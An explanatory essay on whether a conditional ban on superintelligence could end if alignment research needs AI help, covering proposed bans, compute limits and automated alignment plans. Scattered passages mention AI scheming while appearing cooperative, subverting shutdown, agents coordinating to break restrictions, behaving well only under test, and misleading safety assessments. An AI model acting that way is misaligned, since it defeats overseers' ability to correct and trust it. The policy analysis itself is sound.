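# Can a ban on self-improving AI be lifted if solving alignment needs AI?

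## How a conditional ban could block its own end

Superintelligence is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they intend to. Tens of thousands of people, including prominent AI scientists, have asked governments to forbid it until someone knows how to build it safely. The companies expect AI systems to do much of the research that would make it safe, but a ban may well forbid those systems. According to the circularity argument, a ban that ends only when researchers have solved alignment would never end, because it forbids the AI help they need to solve it.

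Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains, the term describes a system's motives, not its competence or morals. An aligned system might be too stupid to do what its user asks, or might faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, attribute the difficulty of alignment to how modern AI is made. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, determines the system's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from these weights why a system made a choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. The resulting misbehaviour is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot,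 but in a system that can out-plan its overseers it could mean that humans permanently lose control. The hardest case to detect is scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

AI that builds better AI could leave little time to fix any of this. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to do this research range from 2028 to 2033. This risk has led to proposals for a self-improvement ban, which would forbid using AI to build or train more capable AI, either as a standalone rule or as part of a wider ban on superintelligence.

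The best-known call for the wider ban is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank, published in October 2025. Under its terms, which Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the prohibition should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Such a requirement for lifting a ban is an exit condition. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an international agreement along these lines and expect it might have to last decades. Their draft would leave today's AI in use. A frozen model is an AI system that already exists when a ban begins and that people may still run but may not make more capable.

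The companies' safety plans rely on AI to help solve alignment. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team said it wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, reasoned that existing alignment techniques depend on humans supervising AI, and that humans would not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, but Leike pursues the same idea at Anthropic. The approach is called automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run and assess the work with varying human supervision. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who publishes on these questions in his own name, has done the most to spell out what the plan requires. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research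 at least as well as the best human experts. The alternative is the human-only path, in which human researchers solve alignment without AI researchers.

### The argument in three premises

1. Governments lift the ban only after researchers have solved alignment.
2. Researchers solve alignment only after capable AI has helped them.
3. Capable AI can help them only after governments lift the ban.

Let S be the date researchers solve alignment, H the date capable AI helps them do so, and L the date governments lift the ban. S must come before L (premise 1), H before S (premise 2), and L before H (premise 3). Together these give L < H < S < L, so each event would have to happen before itself. Since that is impossible, none of them happens.

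A law with this effect would contain no contradiction. Each premise only requires that one event happen before another can, so all three hold if none of the events ever happens. Everyone could obey such a law indefinitely. Programmers call a similar situation a deadlock. Two programs each hold a file that the other needs, and each waits for the other to finish, so neither can proceed even though both are following their instructions. A deadlock ends only through outside intervention. For the ban, a legislature might repeal it, a treaty might collapse, or a laboratory might cheat. In each case the ban would end with alignment unsolved, so premise 1 would have turned out false as a matter of politics. The argument therefore implies that the ban could not end in the way its drafters intend, not that it would last forever.

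The argument depends heavily on what "solved" means in premise 1. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved only when someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely draw on their main abilities. Under that definition, a ban on superintelligence could never wait for a solution, with or without AI help, because the solution includes building what the ban forbids. Premise 1 therefore has to mean something weaker, that there are good grounds, in advance, for believing that a particular way of building superintelligence is safe. The proposed exit conditions seem to use this meaning. Scher and colleagues, for instance, suggest a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems, along with an established consensus that the methods work. A ban could also set a stricter standard, which would make premise 2 easier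 to believe. Carlsmith describes stricter standards that he does not think necessary, including safety at every scale up to the most powerful AI that anyone could possibly build.

### Impossible without AI, or only slower

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak reading, and only the strong one produces a deadlock. The strong reading, strict dependence, is that humans could never align superhuman AI without AI help, however long they had. The weak reading, speed-up dependence, is that humans could do it alone, but much more slowly.

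Suppose, with invented numbers, that human researchers would need 40 years to solve alignment alone, and that AI help would make the work ten times faster. They would finish in four years with help, so a ban that forbids it would delay the solution by 36 years, but they would eventually meet the exit condition and the ban would end. If AI made the work only twice as fast, the delay would be 20 years. If it made the work a hundred times faster, the delay would be only slightly longer than in the first case, at 39.6 years. It could never reach 40 years, because humans would finish by then without help. Under strict dependence, where humans cannot finish without AI, the delay has no limit. Even if they could do nine tenths of the work alone, the ban would never end, because they could never do the last tenth.

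Carlsmith leaves both readings open. He writes that the path through an alignment MVP may be the only viable one, or that both paths may be viable, with the AI-assisted one faster and more likely to succeed on a given budget. He summarizes the case for automation by saying that humans are slow, scarce and, compared with advanced AI, dumb. Slowness and scarcity support only speed-up dependence, because enough years make up for both. Humans' lower intelligence could support strict dependence, but only if the research contains something that no number of human experts could work out together.

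A 36-year delay could still do great harm. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts two harms from any delay, assuming that safe superintelligence would prevent them: about 60 million human deaths a year, and a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Over 36 years, the second risk alone would add up to about 3.5%. He thinks continued delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the danger from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he finds easy to believe for some years but less so for decades. That is a serious argument about how long a ban should last, but it weighs one finite harm against another, whereas the circularity argument claims that a ban could block its own end.

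### The test by capability level

"Capable AI" is not yet defined, so it can mean different things in premises 2 and 3. The AI that researchers need might be less capable than the AI that the ban forbids, in which case both premises sound right but no deadlock follows.

The hardest indispensable part of the research requires some level of capability, R. Under a ban, that capability could come from the AI systems the ban permits, from unenhanced human researchers, or from human intelligence enhancement, which raises people's cognitive ability by genetic, neurological or other technical means. The deadlock holds only if R exceeds what all three can supply together. Otherwise, the research can finish and the ban can end. As Carlsmith cautions, capability is not really a single scale, so the comparison has to be made skill by skill. For example, a permitted system might be superb at running experiments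 but useless at judging which ones matter.

Whether a ban blocks the AI needed to solve alignment depends partly on which systems it forbids. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reads the October 2025 statement, which he signed, as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under that reading, the automated human-level researcher that OpenAI wanted in 2023 might be legal, at least if nobody set it to work on its own successor. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone creates systems that could automate AI research, which would presumably include any system with the skills of an alignment MVP. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI expects a long moratorium to leave room for narrow AI in biology and medicine, which does little for alignment directly but might help with enhancing humans.

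There is a substantive reason to draw the line low. Transformer quotes Carlsmith to the effect that AI capable and empowered enough to help meaningfully with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity. If AI becomes useful for safety and dangerous at the same level, any ban that prevents the danger also forbids the help, and premise 3 follows almost automatically. If it becomes useful at a somewhat lower level, a careful drafter can set the line between the two.

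Timing also matters, because a ban that begins later would freeze AI at a more advanced level. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "Surgical Pause", a strategy that considers how much alignment research gains from experimenting on advanced models. But Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a system that can largely automate AI development, governments must control the running of that system as well as further training. A late ban might therefore have to block the use of an existing AI that alignment research needs.

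### Where the argument comes from

No single author appears to have put the three premises together. Premise 1 comes from advocates of a ban, and premise 2 comes from people who want to automate alignment research. Premise 3 comes from comparing what the first group would prohibit with what the second plans to do.

Carlsmith's essay on restraint comes closest to this argument. He writes that restraint is difficult partly because it has to allow for the alignment research it is supposed to make time for. He criticises schemes that focus on "red-lighting" development and leave "green-lighting" for later. Enhancing humans first would not avoid this difficulty, in his view, because the enhanced researchers may eventually need to work on actual AI systems too. But he treats this as a design problem. He wants a regime of restraint to make room for automated alignment research, and never claims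 that this is impossible.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has made two related objections. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball says that a flat "never" would have troubled him less than the "until proven safe" clause, because he cannot see how existing research could proceed under that clause. In the other, which Shapira records in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he says that researchers have to build at least big parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that under a ban only a specially sanctioned group could do so. This problem is also circular, but it concerns testing, so it would remain even if humans did all the research unaided. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered Ball's wider case against a ban by comparing AI to medicines, whose makers must show that they are safe before selling them. The comparison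 partly supports Ball, because a drug must exist before a clinical trial can test it, and drug regulation works because regulators let companies make and test a drug before they may sell it.

Earlier objections to an AI pause mostly concern the need to have AI systems to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts a "winter" in alignment research, with false speculation hardening into orthodoxy for lack of evidence. *Why I’m not doing PauseAI* argues that if we stop AI research to concentrate on alignment, "we will never figure out alignment", since there would be no reference AI to base the work on. Even if researchers need AI systems to study, they may not need AI to do the research, and frozen models might meet the first need for a long time. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, makes essentially this argument,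 saying that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models that nobody yet understands. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reaches the same conclusion as the circularity argument without mentioning AI help. It expects a temporary moratorium to be extended by default because there is no apparent way to "prove" a new AI safe.

### Which premise each response rejects

People who think AI help is indispensable accept premise 2, so they must either loosen one of the other two premises or oppose the ban. Those who believe humans could manage without it, given decades, reject premise 2, though they can still grant that AI would speed things up. Advocates of human intelligence enhancement also reject premise 2, but they concede that present-day researchers may fall short of R and think smarter ones would reach it.

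A more sceptical group questions the three premises' unstated assumption that AI help, once available, would produce a solution anyone could trust. Scher and colleagues doubt it because early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and may themselves be neither aligned nor controllable. If they are right, a ban withholds little of value, and lifting it early would not make the research succeed.

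Those who would permit limited help, whether from frozen models or from closely supervised new systems, dispute premise 3. Proposals to lift a ban in steps replace premise 1. Carlsmith favours restraint that applies again at each new level of AI, with standards that developers can meet before moving to the next. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has made a similar proposal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants a verified international slowdown in which companies in several countries scale up gradually and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Under such a schedule, the ban is not lifted all at once, so nothing else has to wait for that to happen.

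The remaining response is to accept that the ban would be permanent. Some people offer this as a reason to reject a ban, while others would not mind it. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the October 2025 statement, called superintelligence "by definition" a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody will ever meet the exit condition, with or without AI help.

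## What the proposed bans require before they end, and what AI help they forbid

Two premises of the circularity argument are that the ban ends only after researchers have solved alignment (premise 1) and that capable AI can help them only after the ban ends (premise 3). Whether these premises hold depends on what advocates of a ban have proposed, and their texts range from a one-sentence petition to a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

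The petition is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which Hardin reproduces in full. Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty for MIRI a month later. A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and restricts research more broadly.

Several proposals followed in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they describe a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a bill against self-improving AI. Stan (2026) describes it in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, relying on CNBC, which had a summary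 from Khanna; Stan's outlet had not seen the bill. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, called for limits on AI self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026).

| Proposal | What would end it | Does it forbid AI help with alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | No mention. It covers only the development of superintelligence |
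| MIRI draft agreement | Agreement between the US and China. Suggested conditions include a proven alignment field | It blocks new systems of the needed capability unless officials grant an exception. Existing models may run |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Nothing: the ban is permanent | No mention in the sponsors' summaries. It blocks any system that meets the definition |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | A working federal regulator with rules and a review process | No mention in the sponsors' summaries. It blocks new advanced systems during the pause |
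| Khanna's planned bill | Federal safeguards, and an agency's approval of the activity | It blocks self-improving models until the agency approves. Other help appears to remain legal |
| Brakel's call to limit self-improvement | Completion of the research that would make self-improvement safe | No mention. The answer depends on what counts as self-improvement |

### What would end each ban

Brakel's demand fits premise 1 most closely, because only finished safety research would end the restriction he wants. He asks countries to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He credits the idea to the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. But Brakel does not say who would decide when the research is finished, and limits adopted under political pressure could fall well short of a legal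 ban.

The institute's 2025 statement sets a different kind of condition for lifting its proposed ban, one that depends on what experts believe. Scientists could agree on a method that later fails, or disagree for years about one that works. The consensus also has to be that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is partly a prediction about the people who build it. Even if researchers published a sound method, experts might withhold their agreement because they expected a rushed company to skip it.

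Signatories of the statement also have different standards in mind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the institute that researchers must learn to design AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". That requires much more than alignment, since an aligned system may still serve a criminal. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". A stricter standard strengthens the circularity argument, because it is more plausible that researchers need AI when they have more to prove.

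The statement's other condition, strong public buy-in, is not a research problem. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Some of them would presumably accept it once scientists did agree. But Hardin also lists unemployment, lost freedoms and damage to human dignity among the reasons for a ban, and solving alignment would not resolve any of these. The prohibition could therefore outlast the technical problem. Governments could also keep it after both conditions are met, because the statement asks only that it be "not lifted before" then.

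Scher and colleagues suggest exit conditions for the MIRI draft in the accompanying paper, not in the treaty articles. They say the conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" a proven alignment field, a consensus on its methods, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. They add that world leaders may want answers to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

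The articles give governments several legal ways out, none of which depends on alignment. As MIRI summarises them, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus. A technical body can adjust most definitions and thresholds unless a council member vetoes the change, and the parties hold a review conference every three years. A country can also withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Premise 1 is therefore legally false of the MIRI draft, because Washington and Beijing could loosen the agreement whenever both wanted to. The premise describes what the drafters hope the two governments will do.

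The monitored development project complicates premise 3 as well. If the project has to exist before governments lift the restrictions, then someone is allowed to develop AI while everyone else is still under the ban. That project could supply the AI help that alignment research needs without the ban ending first. But Scher and colleagues do not say what the project might build, or whether it would start work before the restrictions on others ended.

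Two of the American measures would end or allow exceptions when a regulator acts. The Sanders–Casar pause lasts until a new federal body is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A government could reach that point in a year or two without any progress on alignment. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Khanna's ban on self-improvement would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity in question. As Stan describes it, approval applies to an activity, so the agency might let one laboratory use AI for safety research while the ban still applied to everyone else.

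A regulator's rules could still make Premise 1 true. Suppose the new agency required developers to prove that a system would stay under human control, and nobody knew how. The pause would end on schedule, but the agency would approve nothing. Companies would then be waiting for a solution to alignment, just as they would under a ban that required one before it ended. It is unclear from the summaries of the two bills how demanding the rules would be.

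The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, so solving alignment would not lift it and the ban cannot be circular. Dean Ball said a flat "never" of this kind would trouble him less than an "until proven safe" clause. In practice, "permanent" means until a later Congress repeals the law, and some supporters may have that in mind. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill, told its sponsors that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill may never become law, as the Los Angeles Times gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

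A legislature could also set a ban to end on a fixed date. The ban would then end whether or not anyone had solved alignment, so premise 1 would fail. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes safeguards meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, but it does not propose that they lapse automatically.

### Which AI help the texts would forbid

The 2025 statement forbids the least. According to Hardin, it defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. An alignment MVP could fall short of that if, for example, it were excellent at designing and running experiments on neural networks but unremarkable at law, diplomacy or engineering. Several signatories also called for more AI tools that people can control. The statement blocks AI help with alignment only if the help has to come from a superintelligence,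 or if a government interprets "development" to include the steps towards one.

The MIRI draft explicitly includes those steps, and it restricts them mainly by limiting computation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The draft sorts the training of new AI systems by the total number of these steps:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach this level.
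- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the training run in advance, hand over the code and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training. The same sixteen chips would need about two years to get there.

The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times as much as the draft permits. They chose the limit because they expect AI trained below it with current methods to be harmless. An AI that could do alignment research as well as the best human experts would almost certainly need more training compute.

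Better algorithms would gradually undo the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency, nearly twice what OpenAI used to train its open model gpt-oss-120B. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers improvements in training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut its cost, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train AI outside monitored buildings. An international office would classify this research as banned or controlled, and controlled research could proceed under monitoring.

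Alignment research is not on the list, but some of it would be hard to keep off. Training a model to do what its users intend usually makes it more useful, so a single technique can improve both alignment and capability. If Anyone Builds It has the stricter wording. Its treaty restricts any improvement, significant or not, to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which might include a more transparent kind that alignment researchers would like to invent. Yet it lets countries make voluntary contributions to alignment research, so its drafters evidently expect that work to continue.

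Another rule in the MIRI draft could slow human researchers too. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, whether a person or an AI invented them. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to treat any unfamiliar method as a sign of restricted research. Someone who invented a new way to train honest models could test it freely on small models, but would have to persuade the technical body to add it to the list before trying it on a medium-sized one.

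Under Article IV of the draft, the technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, though either the United States or China could veto it. In principle, the director-general could therefore approve an AI built to do alignment research.

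Such approval is unlikely, because the agreement is meant to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research. A good automated alignment researcher would write training code, plan experiments and interpret the results, which are also the skills needed to make AI more capable. A director-general who shared the drafters' aim would have to refuse. Good intentions would be no defence for a laboratory that went ahead anyway, because under the draft anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

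The draft still allows people to run frozen models in monitored data centres and to modify them slightly. Further training of an existing model may use up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take the sixteen chips about ten weeks, but inspectors must approve anything above 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could therefore adapt a frozen model for alignment work to a limited extent, though people disagree about whether frozen models are good enough for the hardest parts of that work.

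This permission depends on a judgement that may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Thirteen months later, the sponsors' release introducing the American bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, included the claim that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is correct, then by the same reasoning governments must also control what existing models do. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be much harder to verify than a halt to training. Inspectors can limit the connections between chips so that the chips can run a model but not train one, but no such limit can stop a model from studying how to make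 AI stronger while still letting it study how to make AI safer. An inspector would have to read the work to tell which kind of research it was, and even then might not be able to. Governments might well forbid both kinds as a result.

The Sanders–Casar ban applies to superintelligence, but its definition of the term changed in September. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar counted any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. That could permanently outlaw a human-level AI alignment researcher if it was good at enough other things. Under the 23 September release, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains, so one that only equalled the best human experts would no longer count.

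Both versions have an alternative test that may matter more, which covers any AI with sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity. If Carlsmith is right that AI capable and empowered enough to help much with safety could also disempower humanity, the AIs most useful for alignment research could fall under the permanent ban however the sponsors define human-level performance. The bill's test is broader than his remark in one respect, because the sponsors' summaries refer only to an AI's capabilities, while Carlsmith also considers the power people give it. A system locked in a secure laboratory might therefore count as superintelligence, even if its operators had given it no means of acting on the world.

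Sanders and Casar's bill is also partly a ban on self-improving AI. Casar said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The sponsors' summaries contain no exemption for safety research, and individuals who break the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. A researcher unsure whether a system counted as "easily modified" would have a strong reason to avoid working with it.

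The bill might reach AI that is already in use. A September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be banned. It also described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated to break the restrictions on them. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has the traits they want to ban. The later release supports a milder reading, in which a regulator would supervise the removal of such abilities. But the regulator would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If it took Schlangen's view of the definition, it might destroy the frozen models that the MIRI draft would leave available to researchers.

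Khanna's bill, developed in talks with safety groups including MIRI, sounds narrower. According to Stan, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. That covers an AI that trains its own successor, but not obviously one that analyses experiments and recommends changes to human engineers. The summary that Stan relays does not specify where the bill would draw the line between these cases.

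Every rule against self-improvement, including Brakel's demand and the rule against AIs improving AIs in *A Narrow Path*, has difficulty separating safety research from AI development. Suppose an AI discovers that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Few people would call that self-improvement. But if the AI then devises a training method that removes the fault, and a company uses the method on its next and more capable model, the AI has helped to build a more capable AI, although its contribution was to make that AI safer. A rule that covers such help forbids much of what automated alignment research is for, while a rule that allows it gives companies an incentive to describe ordinary AI development as safety work.

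A ban can also allow more AI help by setting a higher limit on training compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. This would allow far more capable research assistants, though the MIRI drafters would answer that these could also be far more dangerous.

### Which proposals satisfy both premises

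As written, none of these proposals clearly satisfies both premises. The Sanders–Casar bill does not make the end of its pause or its permanent ban depend on solving alignment. After the pause, approved AI systems could help researchers solve alignment, but the permanent ban would remain even if they succeeded. Khanna's bill, as reported, would let an agency approve AI help before anyone had solved alignment. Either bill could resemble a circular ban if its regulator demanded proof of safety that nobody could provide.

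The institute's 2025 statement roughly satisfies premise 1, since scientists are unlikely to agree that superintelligence is safe while alignment remains unsolved. It does not satisfy premise 3, because it does not restrict AI below superintelligence. Brakel's demand also satisfies premise 1, but it satisfies premise 3 only if "recursive self-improvement" includes AI work on the alignment of later models. A government that adopted both of the institute's positions would come closer to a circular ban than one that adopted either alone, because it would be waiting for a scientific consensus on safety while limiting one of the ways to reach it.

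The MIRI draft comes closest to satisfying both premises on its own. It would do so if governments made the suggested exit conditions binding and the technical body refused every exception for automated alignment research. Either could decide otherwise without changing the rest of the agreement. For instance, governments could add supervised alignment research to the activities that qualify for an exception. Scher and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could trust AI to do this research, do not propose this. Under their draft, human researchers would do the work with frozen models, and the ban would become a deadlock only if they could never finish it.

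## The case that aligning superhuman AI needs AI help

Whether the MIRI draft or any similar ban could end as intended depends on premise 2, that researchers will solve alignment only with help from capable AI. The people who come closest to asserting this mostly work at companies that build AI. They plan to use AI for alignment research in the next few years, so they rarely ask whether humans could solve alignment without it if governments stopped AI development for half a century.

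### From a blog post to a company plan

The plan goes back to March 2022, when Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimum viable product is the simplest version that customers can use. Leike's version was an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger ones. He argued that humans can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and that fully solving alignment may or may not be one of them. Building the smaller product seemed more likely to be within reach, and it could then help with the rest. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. It would also turn money into research, at a time when the field had more ideas than people to pursue them. Leike admitted that the main drawback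 was that a slightly different system might speed up AI development even more than it sped up alignment research.

He was optimistic partly because he thought evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He made this claim in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. If he was right, someone who could never have invented a good method might still recognise one that an AI proposed.

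OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan as building an automated researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. To test its methods, the team planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether it could catch them. Leike and Sutskever also said that a solution had to include evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. This requirement is close to the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute's statement later made a condition for lifting a ban.

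The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, after both its leaders left. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The episode doesn't show whether the plan could work, because the company never tried it at the intended scale.

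OpenAI has kept the aim. Altman and Pachocki (2026), its chief executive and chief scientist, write in *Built for broad benefit* that they expect "sufficient progress" on alignment to require AI systems that work through the research together with the company's staff. This is close to premise 2, although "sufficient" may mean only fast enough to keep up with AI's other abilities. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is on course to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is eight months after the Superalignment team had hoped to finish. OpenAI says such a system could also do alignment research, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

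Anthropic has committed to less in writing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, the company calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including in AI. But the public version sets no goal for automating alignment research, and Anthropic has retired its previous alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. Its researchers are still pursuing the idea. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for instance, copies of its model Claude beat two human researchers on one easily scored problem. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He sees the job as building a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they would trust more than themselves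 to do it well.

Even critics of automating alignment research recognize it as a prominent approach. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, though they fear it would produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

### Carlsmith's argument for building the researcher first

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for humans to do all the work. He now thinks that was the wrong question. He compares the human-only path with one on which people first build an alignment MVP and then solve the rest of the problem with its help. His argument for the MVP path goes roughly as follows:

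1. An aligned superintelligence could safely do excellent alignment research, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP.
2. Weaker systems could count too, and he assumes that they are no harder to make safe. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
3. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP.
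4. Having built it, they could still go on to build the superintelligence, since they would have all their own abilities plus a supply of good researchers.

So the MVP path can work wherever the human-only path can. It may also work where the human-only path fails, because humans might be clever enough to build the MVP but not to do everything that comes after it. Carlsmith adds that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence by hand. Developers assume they will automate more and more of the work of making AI capable, and he finds it natural to consider a similar path for alignment. He warns, though, that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate.

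This leaves three possibilities: both paths work, only the MVP path works, or neither does. Suppose someone assigns these illustrative probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. The human-only path could then succeed in 50% of cases and the MVP path in 70%, so AI help is the better bet. But AI help is needed for success only in the 20% of cases where humans could not finish alone and an alignment MVP would be enough. Carlsmith's argument does not establish how large that figure is, and it could be zero.

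If neither path works, a ban on superintelligence would not end as intended even if it allowed every kind of AI researcher. Carlsmith's remaining option, apart from never building superintelligence, is to rely on humans enhanced through techniques such as whole brain emulation, which runs a working copy of a human brain on a computer. This option is attractive because enhanced people might have human values by default, whereas developers have to find a way to give an AI values.

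Automated alignment research could "work" and still be more dangerous to try than the alternative. A team that relied on a badly aligned AI researcher might do worse than a team that worked slowly without AI. Carlsmith recognises this risk, and suspects that it explains much of the resistance to automated alignment research.

The MVP plan could itself be circular, because building an alignment MVP might require a great deal of research that humans could not do without AI. That help would have to come from something other than an alignment MVP. Carlsmith thinks this problem can probably be avoided. He separates empirical research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He is cautiously optimistic that the first alignment MVP will mostly require a large amount of empirical work of the kind researchers already do.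 He compares this to building an AI that could do physics, which would not require engineers to make many discoveries in physics. A ban that froze AI below the level of an alignment MVP would stop researchers from finding out whether he is right.

This plan is in tension with strict dependence, the claim that humans could never align superhuman AI alone. Carlsmith says in a footnote that an MVP that was merely more efficient than top human researchers would be "only a speed-up". Leike says that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI could as well. Conversely, if many fast copies of a human-level researcher could work it out, many human researchers presumably could too, given enough time. Strict dependence becomes plausible only if the first AIs to do this research create better ones, and these do something that no number of humans could do together. Carlsmith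 and Leike both allow for this, but neither identifies any research that would require it.

### AI as labour

Researchers want several kinds of help from AI, and a long halt would affect some more than others. The most obvious kind is labour. Much of alignment research is writing code, running experiments and reading model outputs, and AI can do more of this every year.

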